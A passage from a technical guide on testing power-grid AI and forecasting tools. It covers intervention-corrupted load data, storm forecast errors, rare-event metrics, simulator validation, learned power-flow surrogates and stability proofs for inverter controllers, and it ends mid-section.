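Successful interventions corrupt the data that later models learn from. Suppose a transformer can carry 10 MW and the forecast for noon is 12 MW. The operator asks a solar park to cut its output by 3 MW, and at noon the meter reads 9 MW. The forecast was right and the intervention worked, but the record shows an ordinary day with no overload.

Slides by Ruiter (2024), in *OpenSTEF*, show how acting on a forecast can change the measured load at Alliander, which serves about a third of the Netherlands. The forecast load rises above the grid's limit, and the company curtails generation to remove the peak, so the peak does not appear in the measured load.

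Records with the peaks cut off may contain no load above the limit. Kok and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may, depending on its type, never predict an overload until overloads start to happen and damage equipment. Decision trees are especially prone to this because their forecasts come from averages of past cases and seldom go far above the highest load in the training data. A linear model can extrapolate, which is one reason OpenSTEF recommends GBLinear for congestion, but the missing peaks will also distort its weights.

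The same records also make the backtest misleading. In the transformer example, the correct forecast of 12 MW counts as a 3 MW error and a false alarm, while a model that had learned to forecast 9 MW would get a perfect score. The better the operator has been at preventing overloads, the more a backtest on uncorrected data favours models that can't predict them.

Kok and colleagues propose estimating what the load would have been without the intervention and training on that estimate. This requires a log of the time, place and size of every intervention. The estimate has errors, particularly where the operator asked for a 3 MW cut and the customer delivered a different amount. Leaving out the hours with interventions would discard the hours that matter most, so it seems better to keep them, mark them as reconstructed and report the score with and without them.

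Customers' own actions can have the same effect on a much larger scale. After Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, ERCOT (2026) estimated that oil and gas operations had reduced their demand by about 4,200 MW and cryptocurrency miners by about 4,100 MW. With these and some smaller reductions added back, the Monday morning peak would have been 84,558 MW, about 9,000 MW more than the grid served. The right figure for a backtest depends on the tool's purpose. Scheduling tomorrow's power plants requires predicting the demand that will actually appear, reductions included, while estimating what would happen if the miners kept running requires the higher figure.

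### Two winter storms and two opposite errors

PJM publishes the error of its day-ahead forecast every month. In October 2025, a mild month, the error averaged 1.02 per cent over all hours and 1.26 per cent at the daily peak (Smith and Kimmel, 2025, *System Operations Report*). In July 2026, the averages were 1.60 and 1.77 per cent (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*).

The figures for January 2026 look similar, at 1.73 and 1.87 per cent. But *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) also lists the worst days. On 27 January, during Winter Storm Fern, the forecast made the evening before was 7.65 per cent too high at the peak. On a grid of PJM's size, that is around 10,000 MW.

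PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) reports that on 22 January PJM forecast a peak of about 147,000 MW for the morning of the 27th, which would have broken its winter record. The figure seemed reasonable because demand had grown since the record of 144,000 MW a year earlier and the weather forecast was colder. PJM had to commit gas-fired plants by the morning of Friday 23 January to have them until Tuesday, so it relied on a forecast made several days ahead. Tuesday was 6°F warmer than forecast on the 22nd. Even the day-ahead weather forecasts were too cold throughout that week.

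Schools and government offices also stayed closed, which affected demand. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., before districts announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. In Texas, ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) similarly attributes lower demand than forecast to closures of schools and businesses, and to cloud cover, which kept some areas slightly warmer.

A backtest that uses measured temperatures would hide most of the error caused by weather forecasts. Testers can isolate this error by running the model twice, once with the archived forecast and once with the measured weather. If the model's error disappears in the second run, a better demand model won't help much. If it remains, they should look for missing inputs such as closures.

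Demand forecasts during Fern were too high, which wasted money but left spare generation. Three years earlier, during Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's forecasts were too low. Figures presented by Sotkiewicz show that at 11:45 a.m. on 23 December 2022, PJM forecast demand of 125,475 MW for 6 p.m. that day. This was 7.87 per cent, or more than 10,000 MW, too low. At 5:45 p.m., the forecast for 6 p.m. was still 4.25 per cent too low.

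The two errors are almost the same size, so they count almost equally in mean absolute error. A correction learned from one storm is risky, because a model adjusted downwards after Fern would have done even worse in Elliott. FERC reviewed the winter of 2026 with NERC and found that the grid had performed well, but still listed better demand forecasting among the remaining needs.

The timing of tests also matters. According to S&P Global, the forecasting vendor Itron understood that ERCOT did not use its upgraded software during Winter Storm Elliott because there had been no chance to test it thoroughly. An ERCOT forecaster said the backup system, which could use only one weather provider, had higher errors.

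Hong and Lee separately measure the danger from forecasts that are too low by calculating how much reserve, as a share of the forecast, would have covered the shortfall in 99.5 per cent of cases. Two of their models had average errors of 3.86 and 3.84 per cent, yet the first needed a reserve of 12.75 per cent and the second 17.45 per cent. Some of this gap comes from bias, since the first model's forecasts were about 508 MW too high on average and the second's were about 326 MW too low.

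A developer could exploit this. When Hong and Lee retrained another model to avoid large shortfalls, its required reserve fell from 28.7 to 13.8 per cent, but its average bias rose from 109 to 1,862 MW and it forecast too high in 79 per cent of cases. They call this "fake safety". The forecast itself now included much of the reserve, so the operator would pay for it without seeing it. A buyer should therefore ask for the average bias alongside any measure of large shortfalls.

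### When the dangerous cases are rare

Screening tools classify each grid state as secure or insecure, depending on whether it has N-1 security. If 100 of 100,000 states are insecure, a useless program that labels every state secure is 99.9 per cent accurate.

A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on both secure and insecure states would catch 99 of the 100 insecure states. It would also raise false alarms on 1 per cent of the 99,900 secure states, or 999 in total.

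| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 insecure states | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 secure states | 999 | 98,901 |

The tool's overall accuracy is 99.0 per cent, lower than the useless program's. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real. Buyers should therefore ask what share of dangerous states the tool catches and what share of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common insecure cases are in the test data. Developers often add insecure cases so that the model has enough to learn from. If half the test cases are insecure, the same classifier's alarms are correct 99 per cent of the time. An operator who expected the same rate in the control room would instead get ten false alarms for every real one.

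### Letting costs set the alarm threshold

Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what an alarm costs. Suppose a preventive action costs 2,000 euros and, if an overload was coming, prevents 100,000 euros of damage. If p is the probability of an overload, acting costs 2,000 euros and doing nothing costs 100,000 × p euros on average. Acting is cheaper when

p > 2,000 / 100,000 = 0.02

so the operator should act whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. If the action worked only four times in five, it would prevent 80,000 euros of damage on average, and the threshold would rise to 2.5 per cent.

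By this rule, the classifier is well worth having. Acting on all 1,098 alarms costs about 2.2 million euros and prevents 9.9 million euros of damage, whereas acting on all 100,000 states would cost 200 million euros. This calculation leaves out the staff's time and the risk that people stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that overloads follow about 2 per cent of the forecasts that give a 2 per cent chance. Testers can check this by collecting all such forecasts and counting the overloads that followed. For 1,000 forecasts, the count should be about 20, give or take nine by chance.

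Acting whenever the probability of overload exceeds 2 per cent means acting whenever the 98th percentile of the load forecast exceeds the equipment's limit. The highest percentile in OpenSTEF's comparison of XGBoost and GBLinear is the 95th. A good CRPS in that comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't measure accuracy at the 98th percentile, on which this decision depends.

Decisions about amounts, such as how much reserve to hold, follow a similar rule. Hong and Lee use the standard result that the operator should cover a share

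q = C_under / (C_under + C_over)

of possible outcomes, where C_under is the cost of being one unit short and C_over the cost of having one unit too many. If a shortage costs 49 times as much as a surplus, q is 49/50, or 98 per cent. The costs themselves are hard to establish. When Hong and Lee estimated them from Californian market prices, some yearly averages gave a q below 50 per cent, which would mean planning to be short more often than not. They concluded that market prices leave out much of the cost of unreliability, and they added an explicit premium for it. That premium is a policy choice, and the operator should write it down before testing.

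### How many clean trials are enough

A tool that has never failed in testing may still fail. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this probability to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a tool as bad as p would rarely pass by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

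For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives 298.1, so 299 trials without a failure support the claim that the true rate is below 1 per cent. For 0.1 per cent, 2,995 such trials are needed. A quick approximation is 3/p, where p is the failure rate.

To support a failure rate below 1 per cent with one failure allowed, testers need 473 trials, and they have to choose that plan in advance. If developers fix a fault and rerun the same 299 cases, a clean result shows only that they fixed that fault, so they need new cases.

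The test must also include enough dangerous cases, because only those can reveal a missed overload. If only one case in 100 is dangerous, a tool that misses no overloads in 10,000 cases has been tested on just 100 dangerous ones, which supports a miss rate below about 3 per cent. To support a rate below 0.1 per cent, the tool would have to miss none in 2,995 dangerous cases.

Independence is the assumption that grid data break most often, since one missed heatwave spoils many hours in a row. In a simple model where each hour's error has a correlation ρ with the error of the hour before, n hours are worth about

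n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, the 8,760 hours of a year count as about 225, fewer than the 299 needed to support a failure rate of 1 per cent. Measuring more places helps less than it seems to. The 55 Dutch series contain up to 1.9 million quarter-hour readings for 2024, but all the nodes are in one small country and went through the same year's weather. Hong and Lee acknowledge that their own significance tests should take correlation over time into account.

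Testers can allow for this by counting whole events, so that a five-day heatwave is one trial instead of 120 hourly ones. They can also estimate the uncertainty of a score by resampling whole weeks instead of single hours. Either method usually shows that there is ample evidence about ordinary days but little about extremes. A region with two severe winter storms a year would need about 150 years to collect 299 of them, and its grid would have changed greatly long before then. For such events engineers have to add simulated cases to the historical ones, so the reliability of the results depends on how accurate the simulator is.

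## Checking that simulators and test data match the real grid

Operators cannot cause a blackout to test a tool, so engineers create most of the dangerous test cases in a simulator. A simulator can produce ten thousand winter storms overnight, but if it makes the same mistake in every one, a tool can pass them all and still fail in a real one. Adding simulated cases gives a better estimate of how the tool performs in the simulator, but it does not make the simulator match the grid more closely.

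### Three kinds of simulation

Engineers use three main kinds of grid simulation, which differ mostly in how finely they divide time.

| Kind | What it calculates | Typical time step | A question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state | Voltages and line loadings once the grid has settled | None | Would losing this line overload another? | Assumes that the grid does settle |
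| Electromechanical | Generator speeds and angles, and smoothed voltages | A few milliseconds | Will the swings after a fault die away? | Leaves out the fastest electronic controls |
| Electromagnetic-transient | The full waveform of every voltage and current | Tens of microseconds | Will a protective relay recognise this fault? | Too slow for thousands of cases on a large grid |

At 60 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. A time step of 4 milliseconds gives about four points per cycle, too few to draw the waveform that a relay measures. A step of 50 microseconds gives 333 points, but ten seconds of simulated time then takes 200,000 steps instead of 2,500. Engineers therefore often limit such detailed studies to one plant or one part of the grid.

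A tool can pass a test in the wrong kind of simulator and still be unsafe to use. Steady-state cases can show whether a switching tool avoids overloads, but not whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a switch. Solar parks and batteries make stability harder to check because they connect through inverters, electronic devices whose controls can react within a single AC cycle.

### August 1996: the planners' model missed a blackout

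On 10 August 1996, power lines in Oregon sagged into trees and disconnected. Generators at a dam on the Columbia River then tripped, and power began to swing between the Pacific Northwest and California. The swings grew until the western North American grid broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, compared recordings of the outage with a simulation that used the region's standard planning models. The simulated power swings died away, while the recorded ones grew. The engineers reproduced the growing swings only after correcting several parts of the model, including turbine controls, a long direct-current link and the behaviour of customers' motors.

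The equation for a single generator shows how a modest error can reverse the result:

M d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − Pₑ − D dδ/dt

Here δ is the angle of the generator's rotor relative to the grid, M is its inertia, Pₘ is the mechanical power from the turbine and Pₑ is the electrical power that it delivers. D is the damping, which opposes any change in speed relative to the grid. After a small disturbance the angle swings to and fro, and in the simplest case the size of the swings is proportional to

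e^(−Dt/2M)

If M is 1 and D is 2, only 5 per cent of the swing remains after three seconds. If D is 0.25 instead, 37 per cent remains after eight seconds. D can become negative if the generators' controls push at the wrong moment, and the swings then grow. If the true D is slightly negative but a planner uses a slightly positive value, the planner will predict a safe recovery from an event that breaks up the grid.

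Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined damping on a larger scale in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, using a simulation of 20 linked generators. The generators settled within about three seconds when the damping, D, was 2. With D cut to 0.25 and the links weakened, the swings lasted well beyond eight seconds.

### Replaying a recorded disturbance

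Event playback checks a model against a real disturbance. It relies on phasor measurement units, instruments that record voltage, current and frequency many times a second with precise time stamps. For a single power station, the procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers feed the voltage and frequency recorded at the station's connection to the grid into the model. The recording takes the place of the rest of the grid.
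2. The model calculates how much active and reactive power the station should have produced. (Active power does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth and mainly affects voltage.) Engineers compare both with the recorded power.
3. If the curves differ, engineers adjust uncertain parameters, such as the settings of the turbine's speed control, until they agree.
4. They replay a different event without changing anything further. If the curves still agree, the adjustment was probably right.

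The last step matters because several different adjustments can often fit the same recording. Suppose a 500 MW generator should raise its output in proportion to a fall in frequency, by 500 MW for a 5 per cent fall. When the frequency falls by 0.06 Hz, or 0.1 per cent, the model predicts 10 MW of extra power, but the recording shows 4 MW.

One explanation is that the control is weaker than its documents state and needs a 12.5 per cent fall in frequency for full response. Another is that it has the documented strength but ignores the first 0.036 cycles a second of any change. Both explanations give exactly 4 MW for the first event. In a second event, with a fall of 0.12 cycles a second, the first explanation predicts 8 MW and the second 14 MW. Because both fit the first event perfectly, an engineer who stopped there might have chosen the wrong one.

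Replaying an event across the whole grid is harder. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the simulation must start from about the same power flow, grid layout and control settings as the real event, and must apply the same disturbance. Otherwise, engineers may adjust a sound generator model to compensate for a different error, such as simulating a line that was out of service that day as if it were in use.

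### Learning the gap between simulator and grid

Calibration is difficult when engineers don't know what causes a mismatch, or when manufacturers keep an inverter's control software secret. Mukherjee and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory propose keeping the operator's simulator, training a neural network to predict its error, and adding the predicted error to the simulator's output.

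They tested this on a standard 68-bus test grid with added inverters. (A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.) They gave the operator's model a damping of 0.15 and an inertia of 1.2, and the "actual" grid a damping of 0.05 and an inertia of 0.7. The inverters also responded differently to frequency changes in the two. Both were simulations, so the researchers knew how they differed. They changed the load suddenly at random places and trained three types of neural network on 1,000 ten-second events.

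All three corrections reduced the overall error on test events by 86 to 88 per cent. The best, a transformer neural network, cut the typical frequency error from 0.065 to 0.012 cycles a second. The researchers then changed the "actual" grid again and retrained the networks on only 50 new events. The overall error was then 77 to 85 per cent lower than the uncorrected simulator's, but the frequency error was only 54 to 73 per cent lower. The transformer was now the worst of the three, even though the researchers had redesigned its retraining after a standard method failed.

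These results suggest that a learned correction can hold for unseen events of the same kind on the same grid. Every disturbance was a change in load, so the results don't show whether the correction would hold for a short circuit or the loss of a power station. It might also take years to record 50 large disturbances on a real grid, which would keep changing in the meantime.

The design is also limited for planning because the network needs to read the first second of the gap between the real and simulated responses before it can predict how that gap will develop. Those data don't exist for a contingency that hasn't happened yet, so this kind of learned correction is better suited to following an event that has already begun. A corrected parameter does carry over to future contingencies because it changes the physics in the model.

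Mukherjee and colleagues recommend testing each updated correction against acceptance criteria, on events kept out of training, before anyone uses it in operational studies. Operators should also keep the uncorrected result visible. If the correction suddenly grows, some part of the grid probably no longer matches its model, and engineers should look for the mismatch.

### Realistic physics with unrealistic inputs

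Even a perfect simulator gives misleading tests if its inputs are unlike real operation. OPFData, a widely used collection of simulated grid states, varies each customer load independently by up to 20 per cent, so the changes largely cancel out in the total. With 100 equal loads, the standard deviation is 11.5 per cent for each load but only 1.15 per cent for total demand. Total demand would hardly ever move by more than 4 per cent, so the data would not include a heatwave, when nearly every load rises at once.

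In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) built a test data generator that avoids this. It multiplies all the loads by a common factor taken from a real demand record, such as Texas demand in 2025, and then varies each load a little. They compared its output with 15,000 snapshots of the Hydro-Québec grid in Canada from 2024, using entropy, a measure of how widely values spread over their possible range. The entropies matched closely, except that reactive demand varied slightly more on the real grid.

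This is encouraging but weak evidence, because entropy measures only the spread of values. A data set in which demand is always low can have the same entropy as one in which it is always high. Comparing one quantity at a time also doesn't show whether the right combinations occur, such as high demand after sunset. The Hydro-Québec snapshots were produced by state estimation, which had already smoothed out some contradictions in the raw readings.

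Testers should also include strange and extreme combinations to find out how a tool fails, but its failure rate on those cases does not indicate how often it will fail in service.

### Protection models on an unfamiliar grid

Protective relays detect faults, such as short circuits, and disconnect the damaged part of the grid. They must decide within a fraction of a second. Because faults are rare, developers train machine-learning versions mostly on simulated waveforms. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, September 2026) provides a shared test for these models. It covers four simulated grids, with voltages from 20 to 345 kilovolts. Each model receives 50 milliseconds of voltage and current data at a time. All excerpts from a simulated event go into either training or testing, so a model is never tested on an event that was partly in its training data.

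The main score is balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases a model gets right in each class, averaged across the classes. Guessing between "fault" and "no fault" scores 0.5. When trained and tested on the same grid, the selected models scored 0.83 to 0.95 at detecting faults. They were less reliable at identifying the type of fault, scoring 0.52 to about 0.86. Their estimates of the fault's location were off by 16 to 24 per cent of the line's length, or 16 to 24 kilometres on a 100-kilometre line.

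The researchers then kept each grid's layout but changed its operating conditions and the details of the faults. In several of these tests, the score of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell to about 0.50 because it labelled nearly everything a fault. On one grid, a simple rule that reacts to high current scored 0.916, while the learned model chosen during development scored 0.499. Neural networks scored near 0.99 in some of the same conditions.

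The changed conditions were sometimes easier. On one grid, the error in locating faults fell from 16.1 to 5.2 per cent of the line's length because the new test used a single operating condition and only five fault positions. A buyer therefore needs to know what changed in order to judge a claim that a model did well on "unseen conditions".

Oelhaf and colleagues also moved neural networks to grids that they had never seen.

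| Task | Before training on the new grid | After training on the new grid |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault (balanced accuracy) | 0.87 to 0.98 in most cases, about 0.50 in the worst | About 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Name its type (balanced accuracy, models first trained at 345 kV) | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Locate it (average error, share of line length) | 27 to 34%, measuring at one end of the line | 8 to 14% at high voltage and about 26% at medium voltage, measuring at both ends |

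The worst detection results came from models that used measurements from only one end of a line and were transferred between very different voltages. Always guessing the average position in the training data gives a location error of 30 to 31 per cent, so the transferred models had learned almost nothing useful about location. Some of the later improvement may come from the second measuring point.

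Training first on other grids brought little lasting benefit. The researchers made 72 comparisons between models trained this way and models trained only on the new grid. The ranges of results overlapped in 66 of them. The models trained first on other grids did better in four, and those trained only on the new grid did better in two. A company that has to simulate its own grid anyway might as well train only on that simulated data.

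A model can have a high detection score and still make dangerous errors. On two of the grids, the selected models missed 19 to 26 per cent of the excerpts with an active fault. The detection test also left out harmless switching, so it doesn't measure how often a relay would disconnect a healthy line.

All of these results come from simulated waveforms, as do most results in the field. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 studies published between 2020 and 2024, of which only 16 per cent used real-world data. Many of the 119 studies reported near-perfect accuracy, but usually in tests without noise, missing readings or communication delays.

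Many studies also omitted information needed to judge the simulation. About 52 per cent didn't give the sampling rate, 34.5 per cent didn't give the voltage level and 82.5 per cent gave no access to their data. The field has no agreed reporting standard. In the review, Oelhaf and colleagues propose a minimum that includes the grid layout, the simulation software and its version, the sampling rate, the input signals, and the type, location and resistance of each fault.

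Real recordings are scarce because confidentiality rules stop companies from sharing them, many companies don't archive fast measurements, and equipment may lose data during the fault. Some field recordings are now public, including a database from the French transmission operator RTE. Even a few dozen recordings can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as a distorted current reading. The review also recommends hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real control equipment to a simulated grid.

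### How much faster are learned power flow models?

Grid foundation models are surrogate models that developers train on many grids, hoping they will work on other grids with little or no retraining.

The usual method for a full power flow calculation is Newton–Raphson. It starts from a guess at the voltages, calculates the power imbalance at each bus, corrects the guess and repeats. When operators need a faster result, they use a simpler formula in which flow depends only on voltage angles and line reactance. Engineers call this DC power flow, although it describes an alternating-current grid.

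GENCO, the model that Puech and colleagues developed alongside their data generator, replaces the full calculation with a neural network. Hendrik Hamann, a co-author, spoke of speedups of up to a thousandfold for studies of new connections. The gains measured for power flow with the smallest and fastest version are smaller and depend on the size of the grid.

| Buses | Speed compared with full power flow | Speed compared with DC power flow | DC power flow's imbalance divided by GENCO's |
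|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.8× | 0.5× | 374 |
| 118 | 1.8× | 0.6× | 16.9 |
| 500 | 2.1× | 0.4× | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 28.2× | 0.5× | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.1× | 0.6× | 0.6 |

On small grids, GENCO is far more accurate than DC power flow but saves little or no time. On large grids, it is nearly 30 times as fast as the full calculation, but it balances active power only about as well as DC power flow, which runs twice as fast. Unlike DC power flow, GENCO also estimates voltages and reactive power, which operators need if they are worried about voltage collapse.

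The speedups are larger for optimal power flow, which searches for the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. A larger version of GENCO was 15 to 81 times as fast as the standard solver. This comparison is fairer than most because Puech and colleagues ran the conventional solvers in parallel on a processor with 84 cores. They note that earlier studies often compared a neural network running on a powerful graphics chip with a solver using a single core.

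### Testing surrogates with PFΔ

*PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. The cases vary demand, generation and layout together, with up to two lines or generators removed. Some cases lie at the limit of voltage stability, the loading beyond which the power flow equations have no solution.

The benchmark scores a model by the power that fails to balance at each bus:

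|ΔS| = √(Δp² + Δq²)

where Δp is the imbalance in active power and Δq the imbalance in reactive power. A correct solution has an imbalance of zero. Testers can calculate this from the model's own output, without knowing the right answer.

In the first round of tests, the fastest of three neural networks was about five times as fast as Newton–Raphson, but none of the three came close to Newton–Raphson's accuracy. Models trained only on the intact grid did badly when lines or generators were missing. Adding single outages to the training data improved their results for both single and double outages. From a standard starting guess, Newton–Raphson solved only 65.7 per cent of the test cases on the 118-bus grid. Those cases included some at the stability limit, so its running times leave out many of the hardest ones.

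GENCO later had a lower average error than all three networks. Puech and colleagues trained it on the 118-bus grid, where the average bus handles about 95 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines active and reactive power.

| Test case | Average imbalance per bus |
|---|---|
| Same grid, nothing missing | 0.27 MVA |
| Same grid, one element missing | 0.45 MVA |
| Same grid, two elements missing | 0.58 MVA |
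| Same grid, at the stability limit | 22 MVA |
| Unseen 57-bus grid | 49 MVA |
| Unseen 500-bus grid | 870 MVA |

The first three results are good enough for many planning studies. At the stability limit, the error is about 80 times as large as on the intact grid, and on the unseen grids the output is useless. Averages also hide the worst cases, since even on the familiar grid the largest imbalances were often more than several times the power at an average bus.

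Training on more cases near the limit improves a model's results on those cases but worsens its results on ordinary ones. PFΔ contains only cases with a solution, so it can't test whether a model detects when none exists. That may be the most important result for an operator, because it means the planned state of the grid is impossible.

### New lines, heavy loads and new grids

In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (November 2026), Jolotia and Pareek tested GENCO and two optimal power flow models, LUMINA and GridSFM, beyond their training conditions. They used the DC approximation as the baseline.

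Adding a line increased errors more than removing one did. In a version of GENCO with extra training on the 118-bus grid, errors were up to 5.5 times as large after removals and up to 20 times as large after an addition, though the model was still more accurate than DC power flow. Additions are harder because developers create training cases by taking lines out. If two identical lines connect a city, training on outages covers one line and two lines, so a model can learn both cases and may cope with anything between them, but a third line lies outside that range. Grid companies regularly build new lines, so an operator should repeat the tests before each one enters service.

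The same tests show how a buyer can miss a failure by relying on a poorly chosen score, in this case the error in generation cost. After the testers added a short, heavily loaded line to a 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's cost error stayed at 1.1 per cent. But its settings made nearby generators exceed their reactive power limits by 482 per cent of their operating range, up from 23 per cent before the line was added.

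LUMINA failed for a simpler reason. Its inputs don't include the resistance or reactance of lines, so it gave the same answer however long the testers made the lines. At six times the original length, its error was 1.8 times that of the DC approximation. The imbalance in its solution stayed at 136 MW throughout, so checking the imbalance gave no warning either.

Heavy loads exposed a similar weakness. LUMINA's error was 2.5 times smaller than the baseline's at normal load, but 16 times larger at the loading limit. GridSFM, trained on a wider range of loads, outperformed the baseline up to the limit. But it also gave answers beyond the limit, where the problem has no solution. At 10 per cent above the limit, a power flow calculation failed for 40 per cent of its answers.

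A model's performance on a new grid is hard to predict. Jolotia and Pareek compared unseen grids with the training grids on five properties, including size and the ratio of resistance to reactance. One grid was within LUMINA's training range on all five, yet LUMINA's error on it was 17 times the baseline's. Checking a new grid against such ranges therefore can't establish that a model's test results apply to it. The buyer has to solve a sample of cases on its own grid and compare the results with the model's.

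Those solved cases can also be used for retraining. GENCO did much worse than DC power flow on the 118-bus grid before it was retrained on 1,000 of them, and better afterwards. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model adapts to new grids of up to 10,000 buses with 100 solved cases and less than 80 minutes of training on one graphics chip. Without that step, the model's average error in generation cost is 2.45 per cent, but this was measured under new operating conditions on the 54 grids it trained on, not on new grids.

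A safer way to use a surrogate is to let it supply the starting guess for a conventional solver, which then finishes the calculation and checks every limit. On a model of the Texas grid, Bhan and colleagues found that this cut the number of solver steps by a factor of about 7.5. A bad guess mostly slows the solver, but it may also keep the solver from reaching an answer. This happened on an unseen 10,000-bus grid in one published test that Jolotia and Pareek cite. The operator can then restart the solver from its usual starting guess.

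This protection doesn't extend to screening, where the surrogate's results determine which contingencies receive a full calculation. To estimate how many dangerous cases the surrogate misses, the operator has to run the full calculation on a random sample of the cases it discards, including cases with new lines and unusually heavy loads.

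## Testing whether decisions stay stable under disturbance

Steady-state simulations assume that the grid settles. Whether it does depends partly on its controllers. A controller's command changes the voltages and flows that it measures next, and those measurements determine its next command. This loop, called feedback, lets a controller correct errors but can also make the grid oscillate. Tests therefore have to cover both dynamic stability (whether the grid settles) and output stability (whether a tool's answers stay steady).

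### One controller settles, seven diverge

Suppose the voltage at some point on a local grid is 10 volts too high. A solar inverter measures the error once a second and adjusts its output to remove 30 per cent of that error. The error is 7 volts after one second, 4.9 volts after two, and below 0.3 volts after ten.

Now suppose that n identical inverters share that connection point. Each one measures the same error and removes 30 per cent of it, so the error after each step is

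e(t+1) = (1 − 0.3n) × e(t)

where e(t) is the error at step t.

| Inverters | Factor per step | Error over the next four seconds (volts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 7, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 | Settles slowly |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | Settles almost at once |
| 6 | −0.8 | −8, 6.4, −5.1, 4.1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 7 | −1.1 | −11, 12.1, −13.3, 14.6 | Swings grow |

One of these inverters would pass a laboratory test, and a trial with three would look even better. With seven, the voltage swings further from its target every second, although each inverter behaves exactly as it did when tested alone. Real inverters have limited power, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but customers' voltage would keep jumping up and down.

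Late data have a similar effect. If each inverter acts on a reading that is one second old, the equation becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.3n × e(t−1)

and the swings die away only if 0.3n is less than 1. Three inverters still settle, but four don't. An acceptance criterion for this kind of device should therefore state how many copies the test must include and how late their data may be.

Smaller corrections would let more inverters share the connection point. If each inverter removed only 10 per cent of the error, 19 could share it when the data arrive on time. The response would be slower, though, since a single inverter would still have 3.5 of the original 10 volts left to correct after ten seconds.

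### What a Lyapunov function proves

Simulations cover only the disturbances that someone thought to try. A proof based on a Lyapunov function can cover every disturbance within a defined range. The function gives each state of the system a number, V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If engineers can prove that V falls at every step until the system reaches the target, the system has to settle there, much as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom.

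For the inverters, V can be the square of the voltage error. After one step it becomes

V(t+1) = (1 − 0.3n)² × V(t)

which is smaller than before for any number of inverters from one to six. The result holds whether the error starts at 1 volt or 100, and nobody has to simulate either case.

The proof guarantees that the error will shrink, but only for the system in the equation. If the real inverters act on old readings, they follow the other equation, which this proof doesn't cover. The system can also settle too late to help. In more complicated systems, V can fall steadily while one voltage temporarily moves further from its target, so engineers need a separate test of how far each voltage or frequency strays before it settles.

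### A learned voltage controller with a proof

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, trained neural networks to control voltage through the reactive power of solar inverters. The networks read the voltages and calculate a target for each inverter, which moves part of the way towards it at each step:

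q(t+1) = q(t) + ε × (φ(v(t)) − q(t))

Here q is the reactive power the inverters supply, v the measured voltages, φ the networks' targets, and ε the fraction of the gap each inverter closes in one step.

The proof has two conditions. Taken together, the networks must respond to higher voltages by calling for less reactive power. The fraction ε must also be below 1 and satisfy

ε < 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)

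where L measures how steeply the networks respond to voltage and ‖X‖ measures how strongly reactive power moves the voltage. Suppose L‖X‖ is 3, which roughly means that the networks would respond to a 1 per cent voltage error with targets that shift the voltage by 3 per cent. Then ε has to be below 0.2. The Lyapunov function is a weighted distance between the present voltages and the ones at which the grid settles.

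The neural network is of a type that always meets the condition on voltage, so training can't make it violate that condition. Earlier designs required each inverter to meet the condition separately. The new proof allows some inverters to depart from it if others compensate, which they can do when they share measurements.

Connecting more inverters can raise ‖X‖ and so lower the largest safe value of ε, as the seventh inverter did in the example. The operator therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever a new solar park connects or the grid's layout changes.

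The proof also relies on a simplified model of the grid. It uses a linear approximation of power flow and leaves out the inverters' internal dynamics. It also assumes that active power stays constant while the voltages settle, but a passing cloud could change solar output before the controllers have finished. With the full power flow equations, the proof guarantees settling only when the voltages start close enough to their final values, and Yuan and colleagues do not establish how close that is.

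They tested the networks on a model of the University of California, San Diego's campus grid, with 49 buses and 13 controlled solar generators, using the full equations. The score combined voltage errors with power losses. On a day kept out of training, the networks lowered the score by 67.5 per cent compared with no control when each inverter used only its own measurements, and by 70.6 per cent when all the inverters shared theirs. An optimiser with complete information lowered it by 80.8 per cent. Part of that gap arises because the guarantee requires reactive power to fall as voltage rises, and the best settings don't always do that. Adding random errors of 1 per cent to the voltage readings raised the score by less than half a per cent, which is good evidence that the output stays stable under ordinary meter noise.

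### A frequency controller that passed the first dip

An unstable controller can pass a test that stops too early. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller developed for small grids that run on diesel and wind. When frequency drops, the controller draws extra power from the energy stored in the wind turbines' spinning parts.

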